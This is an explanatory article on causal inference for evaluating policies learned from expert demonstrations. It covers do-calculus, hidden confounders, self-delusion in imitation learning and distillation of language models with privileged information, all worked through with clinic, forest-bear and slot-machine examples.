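# Transporting causal effects from expert demonstrations and imitation-trained agents to other policies

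## What does it mean to ask how another policy would have done?

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one way of choosing actions would perform, using records of somebody else's choices. It is useful when trying out the new way is slow, expensive or dangerous, as in medicine or robotics. A version of the same problem arises in imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert. The agent's developers often have only the expert's records, but they eventually want to know what would happen if the agent did something the expert would not have done. Causal inference, the study of what can be learned from data about the effects of actions, lets them state that question exactly and tell when the records are enough to answer it.

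### A log from a clinic

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a clinic where physicians choose between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a chronic disease. Age settles everything. It runs on a scale from 0 to 1, with patients spread evenly along it. The physicians give treatment 1 to patients below 0.8 and treatment 0 to the rest. A patient on treatment 0 recovers if younger than 0.4. On treatment 1 that limit is lower by a fixed amount, here taken to be 0.1. Chance variation aside, a thousand patients look like this:

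| Age | Patients | Treatment given | Recovered | Would recover on 0? | Would recover on 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | 300 | 1 | 300 | yes | yes |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 100 | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 400 | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| 0.8 and above | 200 | 0 | 0 | no | no |

The last two columns are biological facts that no log records and nobody at the clinic can look up. With them, we can easily see that 400 patients would have recovered instead of 300 if everyone had received treatment 0. The problem is to reach such an answer without those columns, and sometimes without the patients' ages, since Bareinboim and colleagues later suppose that privacy rules hide the ages.

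A policy is a rule that gives the probability π(a | z) of taking each action a in circumstances z. The expert policy is the policy the demonstrator followed, which may depend on unrecorded information. The target policy is the different policy being evaluated. Utility, written Y and called reward in reinforcement learning, is the outcome to be maximised. In the clinic, Y is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. A demonstration records the circumstances, the expert's action and, in some data sets, the utility that followed.

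Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as supervised learning on pairs of situation and action, in which an algorithm adjusts a policy until its suggested actions differ as little as possible from the expert's. For a policy π_θ with parameters θ that outputs probabilities, this means minimising −Σ log π_θ(a_i | z_i) over the demonstrations i. This objective does not include utility, so the resulting policy, called an imitator, can fit the demonstrations closely and still do badly. It can also do badly because of small physical errors. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a slightly misaligned grasp can leave a robot facing a view unlike any in its demonstrations.

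### Causal models and diagrams

A structural causal model is a full description of how the data come about. In the definition that Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use, it has background variables with a probability distribution over them, a set of variables inside the model, and one function for each inside variable that computes its value from the others and from the background. With U for age and A for the action, the clinic needs two functions:

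A ← 1 if U < 0.8, otherwise 0

Y ← 1 if U < 0.4 − 0.1·A, otherwise 0

The arrows stand for assignment. Changing the treatment can change the recovery, but curing a patient by other means would not alter the prescription.

Hardly anyone knows such functions in practice. A causal diagram shows only which variables depend on which. It has an arrow from one variable to another if the first appears in the second's function, and a two-headed arrow between two variables that share an unrecorded influence. If the ages are unrecorded, the clinic's diagram is A → Y together with A ↔ Y. This diagram contains much less information than the model. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that a clinic where treatment 1 raises the age limit for recovery, and so is the better choice, has the same diagram. An arrow means only that an influence is possible, so the diagram's assumptions are in its missing arrows,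 each of which rules an influence out.

A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that influenced both the action and the outcome. Removing the age column from the clinic's data makes age a hidden confounder.

Diagrams also show which variables can carry information about which others. A path is a route from one variable to another along the arrows, regardless of which way they point. A set S of variables blocks a path in either of two cases:

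- some variable in S lies on the path and emits an arrow along it;
- two arrows on the path collide at a variable, and neither that variable nor anything downstream of it is in S.

If S blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given S in every model that fits the diagram. In the clinic, comparing only patients of the same age blocks the path A ← age → Y and leaves open the direct arrow A → Y, whose effect we want to know. Conditioning on a variable where two arrows collide can open a path instead. For example, if the pharmacy's stock also influenced the choice of treatment, the diagram would contain age → A ← stock. Age and stock would be independent across all patients but dependent among patients on treatment 0, where a patient being young suggests that treatment 1 had run out.

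### Setting an action, and setting a policy

The operation do(a) replaces the function that produced the action with the constant a and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Under do(0), the clinic's second function is "recover if U < 0.4", so the expected utility E[Y | do(0)] is 0.4. Under do(1), it is 0.3. In the log, none of the patients who received treatment 0 recovered, compared with 37.5 per cent of those who received treatment 1. These averages differ from the expected utilities because conditioning on an action selects only the patients who received it, whereas do(a) gives it to everyone.

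The operation do(π) puts a policy in place of the old function instead of a constant. The action becomes a draw from π(a | z), with no link to the background variables except through the circumstances z that the policy can see. For a single decision, the expected utility is

E[Y | do(π)] = Σ_z P(z) Σ_a π(a | z) · E[Y | do(a), z]

The expected utility of another policy is the average utility of setting each action in each set of circumstances, weighted by the frequency of the circumstances times the probability that the policy takes that action in them. Pearl derived this formula in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, a 1994 conference paper reposted in 2013, and Tian gives the same sum for the probability of an outcome in *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012).

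Without ages, there are no circumstances to sum over, so the clinic's formula reduces to 0.4 − 0.1·π(1), where π(1) is the probability of treatment 1. A behaviour-cloned policy that matches the physicians' overall frequencies gives treatment 1 to a random 80 per cent of patients, for a utility of 0.32. The physicians' utility is 0.30, so the clone matches their action frequencies perfectly but not their utility. It does better by luck, because some of the patients it randomly gives treatment 0 are aged between 0.3 and 0.4.

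Of the three quantities in the sum, only E[Y | do(a), z] is hard to obtain. The log gives P(z), and whoever asks the question supplies π.

The formula treats the circumstances as fixed before the action. In a sequence of decisions, this assumption fails for every decision after the first. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of treating alcohol dependence. A physician starts with behavioural therapy or medication, sees after two months whether the patient has responded, and then continues or intensifies the treatment. A new rule for the first choice changes how many patients have responded by the time of the second. The sum then needs another factor, the probability of each response given the first treatment, which must also come from the data.

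### What the data can and cannot settle

In Pearl and Bareinboim's formulation, a quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in any two causal models that fit the diagram and generate the same distribution of data.

The clinic without its ages fails the test. Consider a rival model in which treatment 0 cures nobody and treatment 1 cures patients below 0.3, with the physicians choosing as before. It generates the same log: 800 patients on treatment 1 with 300 recoveries, and 200 on treatment 0 with none. The diagram is the same too. Yet E[Y | do(0)] is 0.4 in the original model and 0 in the rival, so the better treatment in one is the worse in the other. (The formal definition in Bareinboim and colleagues compares only models where every combination of recorded values has some chance of occurring, and here nobody recovers on treatment 0. A one per cent rate of clerical error in the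 outcome column repairs that in both models and leaves them almost as far apart.)

More patients would not help. With 800 patients on treatment 1, the standard error of their recovery rate is about 1.7 percentage points. With a hundred times as many, it falls to 0.17, but the gap between the two models stays the same. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with formalising the separation between sampling error and this remaining uncertainty in 1949. He imagined already knowing the distribution of the data perfectly and asked what would still be in doubt. For example, if some patients never report their outcomes, a larger study will include more such patients. More computing power does not help either, as a proposition in *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) shows. A better algorithm can search faster among the models that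 fit, but the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

In the opposite situation, enough data would settle the question. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) studies logs from a policy that randomises and keeps the probability of every action above a floor. The value of a new policy is identifiable from these logs, and the difficulty is variance. An analyst who mistakes high variance for a lack of identifiability will give up too early, while one who makes the reverse mistake will collect more data in vain.

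Identifiability depends on the diagram, and do-calculus can often establish it from the diagram alone. It also depends on which actions the expert tried. Positivity is the condition that the expert sometimes took every action the target policy may take in the same circumstances, so that P(a | z) > 0 in the data whenever π(a | z) > 0. If positivity holds and there is no hidden confounder, E[Y | do(a), z] equals the average E[Y | a, z] in the log, and the policy's value can be calculated from these averages. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) sets this out for actions as complicated as a generated text.

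In the clinic, meeting one of these two conditions means failing the other. When the ages are hidden, both treatments occur, so positivity holds, but age confounds the comparison between them. When the ages are included, the confounding is gone, but positivity fails because no patient below age 0.8 ever received treatment 0. The log therefore has no evidence about how treatment 0 would affect these patients, including the hundred who would have benefited from it. Any expert who follows a fixed rule based on recorded information produces a log like this. Without further assumptions, the log determines the value of the expert's own policy but not of any policy that would choose differently. Questions about actions or situations that the data-gathering policy rarely or never produced are called off-distribution.

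### Three kinds of data

The clinic's log consists of expert demonstrations with utility recorded. The typical problem with such data is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that influenced both the expert's action and the utility. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that standard estimates of a target policy's value are then biased, because they cannot separate the action's effect from the confounder's.

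Other demonstrations do not record the utility. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of drones that film motorway traffic. The footage shows each car's speed and position but includes no score for how well anyone drove. It also misses the tail light of the car in front, which the driver was reacting to. Without further assumptions about the missing utility, E[Y | do(π)] is not identifiable from any amount of footage. Bareinboim and colleagues show why with a utility equal to α times the distance between two cars, where α is unknown. Changing α does not change the recorded data, but changing its sign reverses the ranking of policies. Whether an imitator could at least match the expert is a separate question, called imitability.

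Developers know what information a running imitator acts on and can log all of it along with the imitator's actions. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data gathered under such a policy have no hidden confounder, even if the expert's data did. The same holds by construction in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), where the system's designer sets the probability of each action. Coverage is a problem in the imitator's logs, because a well-trained imitator seldom does anything the expert would not have done.

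## Why can the outcomes of an expert's actions mislead someone else who takes them?

The clinic's log misleads because the physicians chose treatments by patients' ages, which the log leaves out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) simplifies this problem to a choice between two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. An agent that does not know this has only the expert's records, which list which box the expert opened and what was in it.

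### The prize and the frog

Write Θ for the box with the prize and a for the box that someone opens. In the expert's records, the probability of finding a prize is

P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(θ | a) · P(prize | θ, a)

By Bayes' rule, P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) · P(θ) / P(a). The expert opens box a exactly when the prize is in it, so P(a | θ) is 1 for θ = a and 0 otherwise. Each box holds the prize half the time, so P(θ) and P(a) are both ½. The probability that the opened box holds the prize is therefore P(prize | a) = 1 × ½ ÷ ½ = 1, so the records contain no frogs.

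Under do(a), somebody opens box a without knowing where the prize is. That choice has no connection with Θ, which keeps its original probabilities:

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(θ) · P(prize | θ, a) = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½

The two sums differ only in the weights on θ.

Suppose the agent has learned the statistics of the records perfectly and uses them to act. They give it no reason to prefer either box, so it picks one at random. If it then conditions on its own choice as though the expert had made it, it concludes with certainty that the prize is in that box. It would have been just as certain about the other box. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. More records would not fix it, because the agent's model of the expert is already accurate.

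We cannot tell from the records alone that conditioning is a mistake here. If a stagehand watched which box the expert reached for and put the prize there, the records would look the same, but the arrow would run from the choice to the prize, and opening either box would produce a prize. Ortega and colleagues work through this reversed diagram and find that conditioning and intervening give the same answer in it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) similarly warn in *Causal Machine Learning* that a diagram in which slippery pavements cause rain can fit weather statistics as well as one in which rain makes pavements slippery.

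### The teddy and the grizzly

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) adds a safe alternative, so that the error can change a decision. An agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly bear. In the forest, it then hugs the bear or runs away. The reward is 1 for hugging a teddy bear, −0.5 for hugging a grizzly bear and 0 for running away.

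Rezende and colleagues specify only that the past visitor mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies. For illustration, let the expert hug 90 per cent of teddies and 10 per cent of grizzlies. A thousand visits at these invented rates look like this:

| Bear | Visits | Hugs | Escapes | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| teddy | 500 | 450 | 50 | 450 |
| grizzly | 500 | 50 | 450 | −25 |
| both | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 425 |

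If the log leaves out the bear, only the bottom row of the table remains. The 500 hugs earned a total reward of 425, so hugging appears to have an average reward of 0.85, well above that of staying at home. But hugging whatever turns up has an average reward of only ½ · 1 + ½ · (−0.5) = 0.25. An agent that relies on the log will therefore leave home to hug and earn 0.35 less on average than if it had stayed.

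The comparison reverses even with a much less skilled expert. If the expert hugs a fraction p of teddies and q of grizzlies, the average reward from hugging appears to be (p − 0.5q)/(p + q). This exceeds 0.6 when p is more than 2.75 times q, as it is for an expert who hugs 60 per cent of teddies and 20 per cent of grizzlies. The log gives the correct value of 0.25 only when the two rates are equal.

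The log also doesn't show that the expert would have done better to stay at home. The expert averaged 0.425 over 1,000 visits, and even a visitor who hugs every teddy and no grizzly averages only 0.5. A behaviour-cloned imitator that cannot see the bear would hug half of them at random and average 0.125. Such a clone happened to beat the physicians in the clinic, but here it does far worse than the expert.

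Rezende and colleagues consider agents that learn a model of their world and plan with it. Predicting every future image takes a lot of computation, so many such agents use a partial model, which predicts utility from a sequence of actions without predicting what the agent would see along the way. Any information that the agent's past policy used but the model omits then becomes a confounder, so an agent's own experience can mislead it. To avoid hidden confounders, both the agent's logs and the model trained on them must include everything the agent acted on. Rezende and colleagues give a medical example in which a model learns that leaving hospital makes people healthy.

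The value 0.25 is correct for an agent that must commit to a hug before seeing the bear. An agent that will see the bear before choosing can get 0.5 from the forest, so its planner has to evaluate do(π) instead of do(hug), where π is a policy that chooses an action based on the bear.

### When the two kinds of expected utility agree

Decision theorists have names for the two ways of scoring an action. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by conditional expected utility, E[Y | a, z], where z is what the decision maker knows. Causal decision theory ranks them by interventional expected utility, E[Y | do(a), z]. Let u stand for everything else that informed the choices in the data. If z and u both precede the action, then

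E[Y | a, z] = Σ_u P(u | a, z) · E[Y | a, z, u]

E[Y | do(a), z] = Σ_u P(u | z) · E[Y | a, z, u]

The two quantities are equal whenever P(u | a, z) = P(u | z), that is, when the action gives no further information about u once z is known. This is guaranteed when z includes everything that informed the expert's choice. If the log records which bear was present, a hug has utility 1 with a teddy and −0.5 with a grizzly whether one conditions or intervenes on the hug, and averaging over the two bears again gives 0.25. Ortega and colleagues make the same observation about an agent that sees where the prize is. The two quantities can also be equal for other reasons, for example if the unrecorded information had no effect on utility.

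An evidential decision maker need not be misled by the log. Someone about to hug blindly knows that they are choosing blindly, and z should include this fact. Among blind huggers, a hug is no evidence of a teddy, so their conditional expected utility is also 0.25. The mistake is to treat the expert's 0.85 as one's own conditional expectation. Evidential and causal decision theory would disagree only if the agent's own choice were still evidence about u after the agent had taken account of everything it knows.

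### Past actions in a sequence

Over many steps, a behaviour-cloned agent draws its next action from the probabilities of the expert's next action given the history so far, P(a_{t+1} | a_{1:t}, o_{1:t}), where a_{1:t} are the actions up to step t and o_{1:t} the observations. This is the correct prediction for an expert's history. In the agent's own history, however, the past actions came from an agent that did not know what the expert knew. Ortega and colleagues show that it should instead draw from

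P(a_{t+1} | do(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t})

Past actions enter as interventions and observations as ordinary evidence. After one step, the two treatments give these beliefs about the hidden θ:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The second formula drops P(a | θ), the evidence that the action would provide if the expert had chosen it. The agent still learns from the outcome of its action.

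Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with a row of five slot machines, known as a five-armed bandit. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent.

Suppose an imitator starts with no idea which arm is best, pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. If it treats the pull as an intervention, it lowers its probability that arm 3 is best from 1/5 to 1/13. If it treats the pull as the expert's, it raises that probability to 1/3, because a pull by the expert would favour arm 3 over any given rival by six to one, while the failure counts against it by only three to one. An imitator that makes this mistake doubles the odds that an arm is best each time it pulls that arm and gets nothing.

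In three runs of twenty pulls, the imitator that conditioned on its actions settled on a wrong arm twice. In one of these it pulled the same losing arm nineteen times. With interventions, all three runs ended mostly on the best arm. (The printed runs stick to one arm more than the stated probabilities allow, since even an imitator certain of the best arm should pull another four times in ten. They are safer as an illustration than as data.)

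The corrected rule turns out to be a familiar one. Written out, it is

P(a_{t+1} | do(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t}) = Σ_θ P(a_{t+1} | θ, a_{1:t}, o_{1:t}) · P(θ | do(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t})

An agent can sample from this sum by drawing a value of θ from its current beliefs and then doing what the expert would do if that θ were true. Doing this repeatedly, and updating the beliefs after each result, is Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandits. The agent explores because it sometimes draws values of θ that are probably false. Under broad conditions, its behaviour converges to the expert's, including the expert's mistakes. The noisy expert with the slot machines, for example, averages 0.55 per pull, compared with 0.75 for someone who always pulls the best arm.

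To compute the sum, the agent needs to know how θ influenced the expert and the outcomes, but demonstrations that omit θ do not contain this information. Suppose developers replay a demonstration in which the expert opened box 1, and the agent in training picks box 2. The recording cannot show what would have happened next. Switching to another recording that begins with box 2 does not help, because the prize may have been in a different place in that recording. Ortega and colleagues stress that this problem would remain even if the data contained every possible sequence. Their training method needs an expert who knows θ and can say, at each point the agent reaches, what the right action would have been.

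In many tasks the problem is mild. If the observations soon reveal what the expert knew, conditioning on past actions adds little error. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) relies on this when it distinguishes hidden factors that the expert saw from those that nobody saw. An imitator can use the history to infer the factors that the expert saw, and can learn a policy that depends on that history. But it can infer them only as far as the observations reveal them, because its own past actions carry no information about them.

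### Asking for a good outcome

Developers can also turn a predictive model into an agent by conditioning on success. They label each recorded sequence with the utility it earned, train a model on the labelled sequences, and then have it predict the action that goes with a high label. In the forest log, every visit that earned 1 was a hug, so P(hug | Y = 1) = 1. An agent that follows this will never stay at home, will hug every bear it meets, and will average 0.25. Conditioning on Y = 1 selects the recorded visits where the bear was a teddy, but it doesn't affect whether the next bear is one. Ortega and colleagues describe the choice of a goal as itself an action, which must not count as evidence about the hidden state.

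*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that conditioning on success can fail even when the agent can see everything the expert saw. In the paper's card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. The training data come from players who choose at random. An eighth of them play three diamonds and win, while a quarter start with a heart and win, so only a third of the winners started with a diamond. An agent conditioned on winning starts with a diamond at the same rate and wins two games in three, although it could win every time by playing three diamonds.

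Once this agent has played a diamond, it plays the other two, but its first choice is too cautious because it is based on statistics for a player who makes the later choices at random. The hidden variable is the player's policy, and Douglas and colleagues call the resulting mismatch predictor-policy incoherence. They prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own successful games removes the mismatch in the limit. In the card game, each round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1 to 2:1 and so on.

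Douglas and colleagues also tested self-delusion, using a small transformer and a padlock with fifteen switches. The experts in the training data always knew the code. Ten of its digits never changed, but the other five were random in each game, so the model could not learn them. It learned that the lock opens after an expert sets the last switches, and wrongly predicted that the lock would also open after its own guesses. Further training on the model's own attempts reduced a measure of this error from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate barely changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, because retraining could not reveal the five random digits.

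### Language models with better-informed teachers

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, and each word it writes becomes part of its input. Most of its training text came from people who knew things that are not in the text. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that lacks the information to identify a paper's author and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. With that name in its input, the model may continue as if someone who knew the author had written the name. The researchers' experiments did not include full-scale language models, so their claim about such models was a conjecture.

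In a related experiment from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total over many turns. They edited the history to make some of the model's earlier answers wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though the score for each turn ignored errors carried over from earlier ones. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reason at length before answering were unaffected. Nothing in this task was hidden, so self-delusion about the world cannot explain the result. It looks more like the card game's problem, with the model predicting what an error-prone writer would put next.

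Other experiments vary what the teacher knows. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to recommend flights to simulated users with unstated preferences. One teacher was an oracle that knew each user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. The other had to infer the preferences by Bayes' rule and was often wrong in early rounds. After five rounds with a new user, the models' accuracy was:

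| Model | No extra training | Oracle teacher | Bayesian teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Copying the better-informed oracle helped, but copying the teacher with only the student's information helped considerably more. Self-delusion may not explain the whole gap. The oracle never made a mistake, so its students never saw a user correct one, and they may have done worse partly because corrections were unfamiliar.

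Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, examined the internal activity of models trained in these two ways. The user's preferences were harder to decode from the model trained on the oracle, which also made less use of the information it did hold. Inserting the other model's internal beliefs into it improved its choices, but they were still worse than the other model's.

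In a more extreme case, from mathematics, the teacher has seen the solution. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model solve problems with and without the solution in its prompt. They trained separate copies of the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. The original model scored 54.8 per cent on a 2024 competition exam. The copy trained on answers written without the solution scored 51.0 per cent, and the copy trained on answers written with it scored 20.2 per cent. In a sample of the model's answers, those written with the solution contained about nine expressions of doubt each, such as "wait" or "maybe", compared with about 180 in the others. Kim and colleagues conclude that the student had copied a confidence that only the solution could justify. But the answers written with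 the solution were also about six times shorter, so this experiment alone cannot show whether the score fell because the student learned to express less doubt or because it learned to write out less of its working.

*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports behaviour closer to self-delusion in the strict sense. In on-policy self-distillation, the method it studies, a model writes an answer, and a second copy with the reference solution in its prompt computes how likely it would have been to write each word. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's. The trained model began to cite a "reference solution" it had not been given, in one case rechecking its own calculation because it did not match the imaginary solution. Over 100 training steps such references became steadily more common, while accuracy peaked within the first 20 steps and then fell.

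Yang and colleagues prove that the student cannot fully match such a teacher. The training loss equals an ideal loss plus the mutual information between the teacher's next word and the solution, given everything the student can see. No change to the student reduces the second term. In the example of the two boxes, the teacher always opens the right one, while an uninformed student can do no better than choose each with equal probability, so a gap of one bit remains. In a comparison where the teacher saw only what the student saw, the difference between teacher and student shrank steadily.

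A teacher with privileged information can also succeed every time and still teach the student nothing. In a proof in *PAST* (2026), an answer is a string of binary digits and is correct if all the digits are the same. The student writes random digits. The teacher knows the last digit of the student's string and recommends it at every position, so it would always succeed on its own. But the student cannot see that digit in advance, so for the student the recommendations average out to a coin toss, which is how it was already choosing digits.

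*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, suggests as a rule of thumb that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it will see in use. This is close to the condition under which conditional and interventional expected utility agree, but the rule may be too strict as a guide to which methods work. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained models to use software tools for customer service and travel planning, with a teacher that had a stronger model's actions in its prompt. Their main method trains teacher and student together, rewarding the teacher for completing the task and penalising it for choices to which the student assigns low probability. It outperformed the usual recipe of imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Their version of on-policy self-distillation,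 which succeeded in some settings, also rewards the student for completing the task. In the version that deteriorated in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the student had no such reward and learned only from the teacher's probabilities.

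## When does do-calculus recover the utility of a new policy?

If the forest log records which bear each visitor met, it contains enough to calculate the value of hugging blindly, even though none of its visitors hugged blindly. Do-calculus is a general method for finding such calculations. Pearl introduced it in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* as three rules for rewriting an expression that contains do(a) until only ordinary probabilities remain, which a log can supply. Suppose from here on that the log records utility and that only the way of choosing actions changes. (If the forest changed too, the diagram would need extra nodes to mark the differences.)

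### The three rules

Each rule equates two probabilities when a d-separation condition holds in an altered copy of the causal diagram. Deleting the arrows into a variable represents setting it, since its usual causes then no longer influence it. Deleting the arrows out of a variable leaves only the paths that reach it through its causes. In all three rules, x stands for actions already set and w for facts already observed. Each letter can stand for several variables.

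Rule 1 adds or removes an observation:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

The first rule of do-calculus lets us ignore an observation Z if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we delete the arrows into X. Z then carries no information about the outcome Y beyond what X and W provide.

Rule 2 exchanges an action for an observation:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

Rule 2 of do-calculus lets us replace intervening on Z with observing Z if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we delete the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z. The replacement is valid because the only open paths between Z and Y then run through the effects of Z.

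Rule 3 adds or removes an action:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

Rule 3 of do-calculus lets us ignore an action that makes no difference to the outcome. It holds if X and W d-separate Y from Z after we delete the arrows into X and the arrows into every member of Z that has no influence on W.

An example shows why the exception for actions that influence W is needed. Suppose a pill has no effect on an illness but leaves a metallic taste, and mostly ill people choose to take it. Illness is then common among people who report the taste, because they are the ones who chose the pill. If everyone has to take the pill, the taste no longer indicates who is ill. So P(ill | do(pill), taste) differs from P(ill | taste), even though the pill doesn't affect the illness.

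### Adjusting for a recorded confounder

With the bear recorded, the forest's diagram has arrows from the bear B to the action A, from B to the utility Y, and from A to Y. Ordinary probability lets us split the effect of an action by bear:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_b P(b | do(a)) · P(y | do(a), b)

Rule 3 replaces P(b | do(a)) with P(b). After we delete the arrow into A, the only path between A and B is A → Y ← B, where two arrows collide. Rule 2 replaces P(y | do(a), b) with P(y | a, b). After we delete the arrow out of A, the only path from A to Y is A ← B → Y, which B blocks. The result is

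P(y | do(a)) = Σ_b P(b) · P(y | a, b)

Statisticians call this back-door adjustment. Half the visits involve a teddy and half a grizzly. Hugging a teddy earns 1 and hugging a grizzly earns −0.5, so the expected utility of a blind hug is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. The misleading figure of 0.85 came from weighting the same utilities by 0.9 and 0.1, the proportions of teddies and grizzlies among the bears the expert hugged.

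The derivation works for any set of recorded variables that are not downstream of the action and that together block every path beginning with an arrow into the action. Pearl calls these back-door paths.

Importance weighting reaches the same answer by reweighting individual records. Pearl shows that setting an action is equivalent to dividing the probability of each record with that action by the probability that the action had, given its causes, and discarding all other records. For a policy π, this becomes

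E[Y | do(π)] = E_log[ Y · π(A | B) / P(A | B) ]

where E_log is the average over the log. Writing out the average as a sum over bears and actions makes P(a | b) cancel, which leaves the back-door formula averaged over π.

For the policy of always hugging, we weight each teddy hug by 1/0.9, each grizzly hug by 1/0.1 = 10, and each escape by 0. The 450 teddy hugs then contribute 500, and the 50 grizzly hugs contribute −250. Dividing the total by the 1,000 visits gives 0.25 again. For a policy that hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies, the grizzly hugs have a weight of 0, and the result is 0.5.

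Back-door adjustment and importance weighting agree exactly if the analyst takes P(a | b) from the log's frequencies. They can differ when there are too many circumstances to tabulate, because back-door adjustment then needs a good model of the outcomes, while importance weighting needs a good model of the expert's choices. Large weights also mean the estimate may be imprecise, since the 50 grizzly hugs here stand in for 500. In a sequence of decisions, the weights multiply. If the expert took the target policy's action half the time at each of ten steps, only about one record in 1,024 would match the target policy throughout, and it would have a weight of 1,024.

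### When the confounder stays hidden

Sometimes a log that leaves out the bear is still sufficient. Suppose that the forest is foggy. An attempted hug makes contact with the bear only 80 per cent of the time, and a visitor who tries to run blunders into it 20 per cent of the time. Contact earns 1 with a teddy and −0.5 with a grizzly, and a visit without contact earns 0. The expert can tell the bears apart and tries to hug 90 per cent of teddies and 10 per cent of grizzlies, as before. The log records the attempt, whether there was contact, and the utility:

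| Attempt | Contact | Visits | Total utility | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hug | yes | 400 | 340 | 0.85 |
| hug | no | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| run | yes | 100 | −35 | −0.35 |
| run | no | 400 | 0 | 0 |

Attempted hugs average 340/500 = 0.68, which again looks better than 0.6 for staying at home. With M for contact, the diagram is A → M → Y, and the hidden bear influences both A and Y. We can't use back-door adjustment for the bear, but we can work out the effect in two stages.

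The effect of the attempt on contact has no confounder. After we delete the arrows out of A, the only path from A to M goes through the bear and is blocked by the collider at Y. So rule 2 gives P(m | do(a)) = P(m | a). In the log, this probability is 0.8 for hugging and 0.2 for running.

The effect of contact on utility has an open back-door path, M ← A ← bear → Y, but adjusting for the recorded attempt A blocks it. This adjustment gives an expected utility for contact of 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.35) = 0.25, which is the value of a blind hug. We can calculate it without knowing which bear anyone met.

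To join the stages, we begin with

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_m P(m | do(a)) · P(y | do(a), m)

Rule 2 turns the observed m into do(m), and rule 3 then removes do(a), because the attempt has no further influence once contact is set. The result is front-door adjustment:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_m P(m | a) · Σ_a′ P(a′) · P(y | a′, m)

where a′ runs over the expert's actions. An attempted hug is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, and an attempt to run is worth 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The method works because the fog makes some visitors touch bears they were avoiding, and miss bears they were trying to hug, for reasons unrelated to the type of bear.

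Pearl illustrates this with smoking, where tar in the lungs is the intermediate variable and a hidden genotype might cause both cancer and a craving for nicotine. The example requires that smoking cause cancer only through tar. In most of the statistical literature at the time, measurements of intermediate variables were considered useless, if not harmful, for estimating causal effects.

The answer can be wrong if the causal graph omits an arrow that should be there. Suppose that grizzlies chase people who run and catch half of them. The bear then influences contact directly, and the true value of running is −0.025. An analyst who still used the front-door formula would get about 0.10.

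### Policies that respond to what they observe

A policy that doesn't depend on any observation is a mixture of fixed actions, so its value follows from P(y | do(a)). If the policy depends on an observation z, we need P(y | do(a), z). Pearl proves that we can identify the effect of every stochastic policy that depends on z if and only if we can identify this conditional effect. This requirement is stricter than identifying P(y | do(a)), because conditioning on z can open a path that was blocked before.

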